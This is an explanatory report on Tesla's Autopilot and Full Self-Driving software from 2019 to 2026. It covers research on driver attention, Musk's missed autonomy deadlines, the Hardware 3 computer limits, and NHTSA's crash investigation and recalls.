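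Rare events are also harder to recognise. In 2026 the NTSB reviewed experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and had to spot hazards. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to be right about 80 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, where only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though they were obvious. The two experiments differed in other ways, and watching clips in a laboratory is different from driving, but stopped cars on a quiet highway at night are much rarer than one scene in a hundred.

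Trust makes this worse, because each trip without a mistake gives the driver another reason to relax. To study this effect, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Half had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the lane-keeping system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the study followed the same people over time, so careless drivers choosing to buy such cars cannot explain the change.

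MIT researchers also filmed Tesla owners in their own cars. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on the highway. Drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving with Autopilot on than after they took over. They did not compensate with longer looks ahead. None of the disengagements was an emergency, and the study did not measure crash rates.

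A driver who looks up before a crash still needs time to work out what is happening. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cited, Horrey and Wickens had hazards appear about 2.5 seconds ahead of the car just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds, which left them about half a second to avoid the hazard instead of a full second, and they crashed more often. These drivers were already steering, whereas a driver with his hands off the wheel would also have to take hold of it.

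Some evidence also supports Tesla's side. Lex Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues followed 21 Teslas over more than 300,000 miles, about a third of which were driven on Autopilot. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), they reviewed nearly 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and concluded that drivers stayed alert enough to take over when they had to. Fridman called this "functional vigilance", meaning that a driver can look away often and still look back when necessary.

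The two MIT studies can be reconciled. Drivers may look away more and still handle all the ordinary problems, because most problems build up slowly or are easy to see coming. Fatal crashes come from the sudden ones that are hard to foresee. Road deaths are so rare per mile that a study covering roughly 100,000 miles on Autopilot could not show whether drivers were alert enough to prevent one.

### Can a car tell whether its driver is paying attention?

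The NTSB faulted Tesla's steering-wheel sensor because it cannot detect where a driver is looking. Drivers also learn what input such sensors require. In 2024 the IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove a Model 3 for a month and covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They set off 3,858 warnings, around half of them with at least one hand already on the wheel. They usually responded within about three seconds, and over time they got better at stopping the warnings from escalating, which took only a quick nudge of the wheel, whatever else they were doing.

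Cadillac was already selling a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head. Tesla had looked at eye tracking and rejected it, and Musk said in 2018 that it did so because the technology was "ineffective", according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*.

Two crashes in 2024 gave him some support. Both involved Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, which monitors the driver with a camera. In San Antonio, a driver who was looking for directions on his screen hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The Ford driver had looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash. The car had warned him twice in the last half-minute, but the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that a brief glance at the road could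 reset the warning timer.

In Philadelphia, a drunk driver using BlueCruise hit a stopped car at 72 mph, and two people died. A camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system had recorded her as attentive, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before the crash because her face was pointing forward.

The NTSB asked for better cameras and software that would add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Even an imperfect camera is better than a steering-wheel sensor, but the Ford crashes show that driver inattention was not limited to Teslas and that a camera alone does not solve it.

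### Musk's case against monitoring

Musk made a more ambitious argument in an interview with Fridman published on 12 April 2019, six weeks after the Delray Beach crash and ten days before Autonomy Day. When Fridman asked about drivers' vigilance and using cameras to monitor it, Musk replied that the system was improving so fast that the question would soon be a "moot point".

Musk accepted that monitoring drivers makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a person. He argued that once the software is many times safer, a human supervisor adds very little and could do harm by intervening wrongly. He compared it to elevators, which once had operators working a lever and are now safer without them. He expected Tesla to need checks for hands on the wheel for at least another six months. He thought human intervention might start to make the car less safe by the end of 2019, and said he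 would be shocked if that had not happened by the end of 2020.

Simple arithmetic shows that the logic is sound. The car in the earlier example needs help every 1,000 miles and would crash every 10,000 if left alone. To match the average human record of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, its driver has to prevent 49 out of every 50 crashes. If the driver grows complacent and prevents only 45 out of every 50, the car crashes every 100,000 miles, five times as often.

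If the software improved until it would crash only once in 10 million miles on its own, a human supervisor could prevent at most one crash over that distance. A supervisor who panicked and caused a crash every 5 million miles would add two, so the car would be safer with nobody at the wheel.

Musk and the NTSB were therefore describing different stages of the same technology, and they disagreed about how soon Tesla would get from one to the other. Musk's forecast to investors also became a reason not to change the design, since there was little reason to spend time on a better driver engagement system if the transition would take only a few months. If it took years, hundreds of thousands of people would be supervising their cars in the meantime, monitored by a sensor that could not detect where they were looking.

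The weakness of the argument is that the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If Tesla had improved its monitoring and Musk had turned out to be right, the company would have wasted some engineering work and annoyed some drivers, and it could have switched the feature off with a software update. If Tesla did not improve its monitoring and he was wrong, people could die. The Model 3 already had a cabin camera, so hardware was not much of an obstacle, at least in that car.

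In Tesla's defense, strict monitoring could lead to more crashes if constant warnings made people turn Autopilot off and they drove worse without it. That depends on whether Level 2 systems like Autopilot prevent crashes. A 2024 IIHS study, which the NTSB cited, compared Nissans and BMWs that had such systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking, and found no reduction in crashes. The study did not include Teslas, so it does not settle whether Autopilot prevents crashes, but it does mean that Tesla could not simply assume that it does.

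Three days after Autonomy Day, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, looked down for a phone he had dropped, and his Model S hit and killed a pedestrian. Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers' attention in 2021, after the last of the dates in Musk's 2019 prediction had passed.

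## What owners received as the deadlines passed, 2020 to 2024

Musk had promised that Full Self-Driving would be feature complete by the end of 2019. At year's end, cars whose owners had paid for it could change lanes and take exits on highways, park themselves, and drive slowly across a parking lot to their owners. They could not make turns on city streets or stop for a red light. In April 2020 Tesla added a feature that slowed the car for traffic lights and stop signs. At first it stopped for green lights too, unless the driver pressed the accelerator or the gear stalk to continue.

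### The first beta, October 2020

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of drivers "Autosteer on City Streets", which became known as FSD Beta. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) described the car as following a route on ordinary streets to the driver's chosen destination, making turns and responding to signs and signals. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* argued that this was what Musk had meant by "feature complete", which would mean he was about ten months late.

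Drivers still had to handle many situations themselves. In November 2020 Tesla sent the California DMV a letter listing things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris, bad weather and unmapped roads. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quoted the list. In the letter, which Muscle Cars & Trucks also quoted, Tesla said the system might not alert the driver when it needed help. The Full Self-Driving option cost $10,000 by then.

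Some early results were poor. In a 13-minute video from Oakland, a Model 3 running the beta seemed "hapless and utterly confused", according to a Road & Track account that Touretzky (2021) shared with a mailing list for AI researchers in *when technology doesn't work and lives are at risk*. One video is weak evidence of how the software usually drove, but it shows what a tester had to be ready for.

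### What Tesla told California

California requires a permit for cars at Level 3 or above, but not for driver assistance, so the DMV had been asking Tesla about FSD since late 2019. Tesla's lawyer, Eric Williams, answered in December 2020 that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", as Carscoops reported. In an email on 28 December he classed both as Level 2, according to Autoblog (2021). He also told the DMV that Tesla expected City Streets to change little before it reached all customers, and that the final release would still be Level 2.

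That same month, Musk said at an awards ceremony that he was "extremely confident" of releasing full autonomy to Tesla's customers in 2021. When the moderator asked whether he meant Level 5, he answered, "Yes, yes," according to NBC Bay Area. In January he told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year.

The DMV asked about the difference on a call on 9 March 2021 with Tesla representatives, including CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*, 2021). An official's notes, which the California DMV (2021) later released, record Moore's answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Tesla's representatives said Musk was extrapolating from the software's rate of improvement. They could not say whether that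 rate would get Tesla to Level 5 by the end of the year.

Moore also told the DMV that a car would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to reach the higher levels of automation. At the time, the cars in the trial had driven just over 153,000 miles in total.

There were 824 of those cars, in 37 states, and Tesla employees had 753 of them. Tesla had telephoned each participant to explain what the feature could and could not do, but it was about to double the group and planned to replace the calls with a video. Four days later Musk tweeted that the beta had reached about 2,000 owners with "No accidents to date", as International Business Times reported. He added that Tesla had removed some drivers for not watching the road. At the average human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, ordinary drivers would have about a three in four chance of covering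 153,000 miles without one. A crash-free record over that distance, with people supervising, therefore could not show much about the software.

Electrek argued that Tesla had not contradicted itself, because City Streets was one feature and Tesla could later add another that moved responsibility from the driver to the car. Williams had written that any such feature would go through its own testing and approvals. Tesla's lawyers also had reason to describe the system modestly, because a higher level of automation would have brought it under California's permit rules. Stanford CIS (2021), a law and technology centre, similarly distinguished between how FSD worked, as driver assistance, and the automated driving Tesla aspired to.

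That defence is valid for the letters but not for the timetable, because Musk was promising customers Level 5 within a year and the engineer the DMV asked about it would not support that date. In April the DMV wrote to Tesla that public misunderstanding of the technology's limits "can have tragic consequences".

### Cameras without radar

In his March 2021 tweet, Musk also announced that the next major release would use "pure vision", without radar. In May, Tesla began building Model 3s and Model Ys for North America with no radar.

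The change was meant to end conflicts between the radar and the cameras, which forced the software to choose which reading to use. If it relied on the radar's reflections from bridges and signs, the car might brake for an overpass. Tesla's radar could also lose track of a car ahead that braked hard. Musk argued that cameras gave far more precise information, so Tesla would do better to improve them than to keep combining the two. The company trained its neural networks to estimate distance and speed from video. Dropping the radar also saved the cost of a part.

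Tesla initially limited Autosteer to 75 mph on the new cars without radar and made them leave a longer gap to the vehicle in front. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints of sudden, unnecessary braking in recent Model 3s and Model Ys. Radar-equipped Teslas had also braked unnecessarily, and removing radar was partly meant to fix this. The complaints suggest that the problem persisted, though they do not prove that removing radar caused it.

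In the longer term, removing radar left the cars without a sensor that measures distance and speed directly and works in fog, darkness and low sun, when a camera may see little. Niedermeyer had argued for this kind of backup in 2019, and NHTSA later investigated FSD crashes in glare and fog. Tesla went further in late 2022, when it began removing the ultrasonic sensors that cars use for parking. In 2023 it put radar hardware back into some Model S and Model X cars, but the driving software did not use it.

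### From high scores to everyone who had paid

In autumn 2021 Tesla let owners who had bought FSD apply for the beta. It gave each applicant a safety score out of 100, based on hard braking, sharp turns, following distance, collision warnings and how often Autopilot had locked the driver out for inattention. Drivers with perfect scores got the software first, in October, and Tesla then gradually lowered the required score.

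The score was a sensible way to keep reckless drivers out, but most of it measured how people drove the car themselves. Only the lockouts measured how well they watched the computer drive, which someone who brakes gently and keeps a good distance may still do badly. Because the score selected careful drivers, any good results from this stage might not be repeated once everyone had access.

By September 2022 about 160,000 people in the United States and Canada had the beta. That month Tesla raised the price to $15,000. In November it dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the package. The car could attempt most of a city trip, but the driver still had to watch all of it and correct any mistakes, as had been the case since October 2020. On highways the cars still ran older Autopilot software.

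Tesla had also deliberately programmed some of the beta's driving errors. One setting let a car roll slowly through an all-way stop if the intersection looked clear, as many drivers do. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled the software and switched the function off.

### The February 2023 recall

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about how FSD Beta behaved in four situations, and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The recall covered all 362,758 cars that had the beta or were about to get it.

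Tesla and the regulator, NHTSA, described the same faults differently. Tesla wrote that the car might "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" and listed four conditions, one of which was "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at a stop sign. NHTSA wrote that the car might enter an intersection "without coming to a complete stop", go straight from a turn-only lane, or enter an intersection on a yellow light without enough caution. The fourth fault concerned changes in the speed limit.

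Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The low number of claims is not very reassuring, because a driver who brakes in time at a stop sign has little reason to file one. In its recall filing, Tesla said that drivers were responsible for constant supervision, but also that the car might break traffic law "before some drivers may intervene". That risk was enough for NHTSA to act, even without a known death.

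Fortune (2023) described the recall as the most serious action yet against Tesla and as part of NHTSA's wider investigation of the company's driving systems. Tesla paused new installations and sent out the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. The same update extended the FSD software to highways.

### Version 12

Until version 12, FSD worked in stages. Neural networks turned the camera images into a description of the road, including lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. Planning software then determined what the car should do, largely using rules that engineers had written by hand. A rule might require the car to stop at a line or leave a certain gap when passing a cyclist.

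Each rule covers only the situations its author had in mind. A rule against crossing a double yellow line, for example, may need an exception for passing a delivery van that has blocked the lane when nothing is coming. Every exception needs more code, and the exceptions begin to conflict. The description of the road also leaves things out. If nobody thought to include which way a pedestrian is looking, the planner cannot use that information.

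Tesla replaced the rules for city streets with a single neural network, trained "end to end" to turn camera video into driving commands. In the simplest form of this method, engineers collect clips of people driving well and have the network predict what each driver did. Training software then adjusts the whole network, from the part that handles pixels to the part that steers, to reduce the error in its predictions. Engineers don't have to write a rule for getting around a delivery van if the clips include enough drivers doing it.

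Tesla said it had removed more than 300,000 lines of code. Ordinary customers began to receive version 12 in early 2024, and many found that it drove more smoothly and more like a person. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive*, saw version 12 as the clearest evidence that driverless Teslas might be only a matter of time, because progress now seemed to depend on how fast Tesla could train its model. Musk had set aside $10 billion for training and running AI models that year.

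The new design also made faults harder to trace and repair. After the 2023 recall, engineers could find the code that handled stop signs and change it. Version 12 had no such code for city streets, so to correct a fault they had to find more examples of the right behaviour, retrain the network and check that it had not become worse at something else. Tesla also had to choose its examples carefully, because drivers often roll through stop signs and a network trained on typical drivers would do the same.

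In spring 2024 Tesla renamed the package from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* recounts that the California DMV had already filed formal accusations about Tesla's advertising in November 2023. The new name described the driver's role more accurately but did not change that role. Tesla also cut the price to $8,000, although Musk had long said it would keep rising.

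By late 2024, the newest cars could make a whole trip from one parking space to another, with the driver watching. This was close to the trip Musk had described to ARK for the end of 2019, but the cars lacked the reliability he had promised. In October 2024 he posted that FSD would "soon" go more than 10,000 miles between critical interventions. Tesla published no figures to support this. Hetzner cited an estimate of about 125 miles from a website where owners log their own trips. That estimate is rough, because the owners were volunteers and may have judged differently which interventions were necessary. Even 10,000 miles would have been only 1 percent of the lower figure that Moore gave the DMV.

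### The dates Musk gave

Musk kept setting new deadlines throughout this period:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Robotaxis functionally ready | 2020 | A small group got a supervised beta in October |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | 2020 | Tesla told the DMV in December that FSD was Level 2 |
| December 2020 and January 2021 | Level 5 for customers, and cars more reliable than people | 2021 | FSD was still Level 2, and only drivers with high safety scores could join the beta |
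| April 2022 | Cameras and neural networks as capable as a human driver | 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| April 2022 | Mass production of a purpose-built robotaxi | 2024 | Tesla showed the Cybercab in October 2024 and started slow production in 2026 |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the US | 2022 | All North American buyers could get the beta from November, with supervision |
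| May and July 2023 | Full autonomy, perhaps Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | FSD was still Level 2 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | 2025 | A taxi service opened in Austin in June with a Tesla employee in each car, and owners still had to supervise |

Musk came closest to fulfilling his prediction with the wide release of the Full Self-Driving beta in 2022, if a supervised system counts as self-driving. He sometimes hedged, saying in July 2023, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

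Tesla told the DMV that Musk was extrapolating, which fits this pattern. When software is new, engineers can remove its most common mistakes quickly, and each version feels much better than the last. But to get from 125 miles between interventions to a million, Tesla would have to double the figure 13 times. That would take six and a half years if it doubled every six months. To get there in one year, Tesla would have to double it every four weeks.

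### The computer in the 2019 cars

Musk had also promised that cars with the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, known as Hardware 3, would need only a software update to drive themselves. Tesla replaced the computers in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. In January 2023 it started fitting a more powerful computer, Hardware 4, with sharper cameras.

At first, having the newer computer made little difference, because FSD ran on Hardware 4 as though it were Hardware 3 and shrank the camera images to match. That changed in late 2024, when Tesla released version 13 for Hardware 4 only. In January 2025, Musk acknowledged to investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of Hardware 3 owners who had bought FSD, which he expected to be "painful and difficult".

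In April 2026 he went further and said that Hardware 3 could not run unsupervised FSD. He cited its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from memory. Hardware 3 can read 48 gigabytes a second and Hardware 4 can read 384, according to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026), a Chinese car-news report. The computer has to read its neural network from memory over and over. If it reads the whole network 36 times a second, the network can be at most about 1.3 gigabytes on Hardware 3, against nearly 11 on Hardware 4. The move to larger, end-to-end networks therefore made Hardware 3's low bandwidth a more serious problem.

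At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk blamed a fault in a controller. According to Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, Hardware 3 should have had a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth but had only an eighth.

In April Musk had offered owners either new computers and cameras, which Tesla would fit in small workshops in major cities, or a discount on a newer car. In June Tesla began sending Hardware 3 cars a reduced version of the software, V14 Lite, which requires supervision. By August it had given no timetable for the workshops. An independent team had converted a 2022 Model 3 by replacing its computer and all its cameras, so the job is possible. One analyst estimated that Tesla might charge $3,000 to $5,000 for it. About four million Teslas have Hardware 3. If one in five of their owners bought FSD, upgrading those cars for free would be worth $2.4 billion to $4 billion at that price.

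In October shareholders voted a question about free upgrades fifth for Tesla's earnings call. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions. At the December meeting an owner asked whether people like him could move their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount. Musk said yes but gave no amount, date or conditions, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Two days later Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March. Some owners have sued for their money back.

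Even if these owners bought a new Tesla, it would not yet do what Musk described in 2019. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, still requires the driver to watch the road. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors in October that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year".

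## The federal investigation of Autopilot, 2021 to 2024

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021. Musk had promised that customers would have full autonomy that year. The agency had identified eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla drove into a scene where emergency crews were dealing with an earlier incident. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), the summary that opened the case. All eleven cars were using Autopilot, or at least its cruise control, as they approached the scene. The investigation covered an estimated 765,000 Teslas.

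Although most of the crashes happened after dark, the scenes had flashing lights, flares, road cones or an illuminated arrow board to alert approaching drivers. Tesla's defenders could point to the truck that turned across the car's path in the 2016 Williston crash, but a driver's failure to see a fire engine with its lights on is harder to explain.

### Sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles

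By June 2022 NHTSA had added six crashes to its list and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, California, where the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. The sixteen crashes then on the list all happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autopilot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

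The cars reacted much later than that. In most of the sixteen crashes, the forward collision warning came on just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of the cars gave no attention alert during the driver's last stretch on Autopilot. NHTSA found that only two drivers had received an alert in the five minutes before the crash.

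The steering-wheel sensor could not detect where a driver was looking, which the NTSB had complained about since 2017. The absence of alerts therefore meant only that the drivers were holding the wheel. According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA concluded that people were complying with Tesla's system but were not necessarily paying attention.

This weakened one of Tesla's defences. Tesla could fairly say that these drivers had not been watching the road, but it was harder to say that they had ignored the car's warnings, because most had received few or none.

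NHTSA also closely examined 191 crashes of all kinds involving Autopilot, FSD or related features. It excluded 85 because they had other causes, such as another driver, or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to step in when needed or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be that the driver used the system where the owner's manual warned it might not work properly, such as on ordinary roads or in rain, snow or ice.

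Full logs were available for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those 43 the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence than the eleven emergency-scene crashes, because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel when they saw the crash coming.

On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covered about 830,000 cars. The agency had already asked twelve other manufacturers for data on their Level 2 systems and questioned Tesla about a software update meant to help the cars detect emergency lights in the dark.

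### What a driver can do in eight seconds

A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 103 feet a second, so a driver who can first see the scene eight seconds before reaching it is more than 800 feet away.

An alert driver might take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake hard on a dry road, slowing at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. The car would travel 154 feet before the brakes came on and another 234 feet before it stopped, or 388 feet in all. A more hesitant driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and braked half as hard would need about 725 feet.

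| Time the hazard is visible | Distance covered at 70 mph | Alert driver | Hesitant driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 205 feet | Hits it at about 62 mph | Hits it at 70 mph |
| 5 seconds | 513 feet | Stops with 125 feet to spare | Hits it at about 47 mph |
| 8 seconds | 821 feet | Stops with about 430 feet to spare | Stops with about 95 feet to spare |

With eight seconds available, the alert driver could look away for the first four and still stop in time. Either driver might also be able to change lanes.

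Real drivers would do somewhat worse than this. A driver may see lights ahead without realising at once that the vehicle is stopped, and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. The eight seconds is also an average, so some drivers had less. But none of this explains why no driver in the eleven crashes with detailed data had done anything by two seconds before impact.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA then widened its review to 956 crashes reported through August 2023, in all of which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. For the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, investigators studied video from the cars' cameras, data logs and data from event data recorders, which store a car's speed and controls around a crash. They examined the other 510, from the following year, less thoroughly, relying mainly on Tesla's written accounts. They had video and logs for only some of these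 later crashes, and gave each assessment a confidence level.

The agency set aside 489 crashes and kept 467, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation. A longer paper that NHTSA published the same day gives the breakdown:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | **467** | **13** |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
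| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Autopilot cannot be blamed for all 956 crashes, or for all 29 of the fatal ones. But NHTSA set some crashes aside without clearing the software. It excluded 131 because it could not tell what had happened, and 75 because they involved FSD Beta and the investigation concerned Autopilot. Sixty of the FSD Beta crashes came from the final year of the review, during which Tesla opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought it.

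All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA kept in its analysis were frontal, and they killed 14 people. In these crashes, Autopilot encountered something it could not detect or plan for, and the driver was not ready to take over. Because neither braked, the car often hit at close to the speed it had been traveling.

NHTSA described two of these frontal crashes. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, drove into the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The crash was fatal and closely resembled the one at Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, another Model Y, travelling at highway speed in North Carolina, hit a child getting off a school bus. The child was airlifted to hospital with serious injuries.

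In the accidental-override crashes, the driver had cancelled Autosteer by pulling on the wheel, but the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override, so the driver had little time to notice that nobody was steering.

The slippery-road crashes are weaker evidence of driver inattention, because a car that loses its grip on a wet road leaves its lane almost immediately, and even an alert driver may not be able to regain control. NHTSA said Tesla advised against using Autosteer in such conditions but did not do enough to prevent it.

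The two closing documents also give different injury counts. The longer paper attributes 49 injuries to the 211 frontal crashes, but its table records injuries only for the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, so the figure appears to cover only 143 of the 211. The shorter summary gives 54 injuries for all 467 crashes.

Even 54 injuries is probably too low a count. The three types of crash in the detailed analysis alone add up to 53, which would leave only one injury for the 216 crashes from the following year, and the child in North Carolina would be that one.

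### How long the drivers had

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, which at 70 mph is enough for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. The driver had less than two seconds in only eight crashes, and NHTSA argued that quick action could have made even those less severe.

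The agency also worked out how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered less than one second before impact. One second of hard braking slows a car by only about 15 mph, so a car going 70 mph would still hit the obstacle at about 55 mph.

NHTSA found crashes in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all across every version of Tesla's hardware. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, as had the drivers in the emergency-scene crashes.

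These figures describe how the crashes happened, not how often Autopilot crashes. They exclude drivers who looked up and braked in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also did not compare the 109 crashes with similar ones in manually driven cars, where distracted drivers also brake late. The evidence therefore does not show whether Autopilot makes a driver more or less likely to crash over a given distance. It does show that many people using Autopilot missed hazards that were in plain view for a long time, and that Tesla's checks did not detect their inattention.

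### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak driver engagement system with an Autopilot that was easy to switch on, did a lot of the driving and worked in many places. The agency said this resulted in a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Autopilot drove smoothly enough to encourage trust, but Tesla monitored its drivers as though they had little temptation to look away. A crude sensor in the steering wheel may be enough for a system that drifts around in its lane and needs correcting every minute, because the driver has to keep watching. A system that drives smoothly for an hour tempts drivers to stop watching, so it needs a much better way of detecting inattention.

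NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". One difference was in how the systems handled small steering adjustments, which drivers often want to make, for example to leave more room beside a truck. The other systems that NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment, pausing lane-centering and then resuming it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input, and if the driver pushed through the resistance, Autosteer switched off. NHTSA thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The design also helps to explain the accidental-override crashes, since a driver who meant only to adjust the car's path could switch off Autosteer by mistake.

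The agency also objected to the name Autopilot, as the NTSB's Christopher Hart had in 2017. Other carmakers generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver still has work to do.

Tesla's automatically collected crash data could make Tesla look worse than its competitors even if its system were no more dangerous. NHTSA replied that this did not fully explain the difference in crash reports. It said it had looked beyond the number of crashes to what happened in each one, including how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver could reasonably have avoided it.

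That is a good answer to the criticism that NHTSA merely counted reports. It is less convincing as support for calling Tesla an outlier, because the agency's closing paper gives no crash figures for the other companies. The paper's evidence that Tesla differed from its competitors is mostly about design. Later crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise showed that a system with a driver-facing camera could fail in a similar way.

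### Tesla's recall and its disagreement

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023. On 5 December Tesla decided to issue a voluntary recall, and it filed the papers on 12 December. The recall covered every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer, a total of 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It stated that the driver, as the operator of the car, is responsible for keeping hands and attention on the task. Tesla said it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It had taken a similar position in the FSD Beta recall that February. Tesla had found nine warranty claims that might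 be related.

NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the filing that the controls could be insufficient. Tesla placed the responsibility on drivers who misused the feature, but NHTSA said Tesla should have foreseen that misuse.

In public, Tesla defended Autopilot more firmly, arguing that customers were "far safer" when they could decide for themselves where to use it, according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million miles for Tesla drivers who were not using it. These rates are not directly comparable, because Autopilot was meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile whoever is driving. They therefore don't show that stricter limits would lead to more deaths by pushing people back to driving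 unaided. NHTSA also noted that Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes in which an air bag or a similar device fires.

### What the software changed

Tesla sent out the recall as a software update, starting with version 2023.44.30. It had five parts, which NHTSA listed in a letter to the company the following May, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

| Problem | Change | Limits of the change |
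|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | An option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, so that overriding the steering also cancels cruise control | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights and stop signs | Autosteer still works on those roads |
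| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after it is switched on | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was and how long it sampled |
| Drivers stopped paying attention during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera | Applies only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

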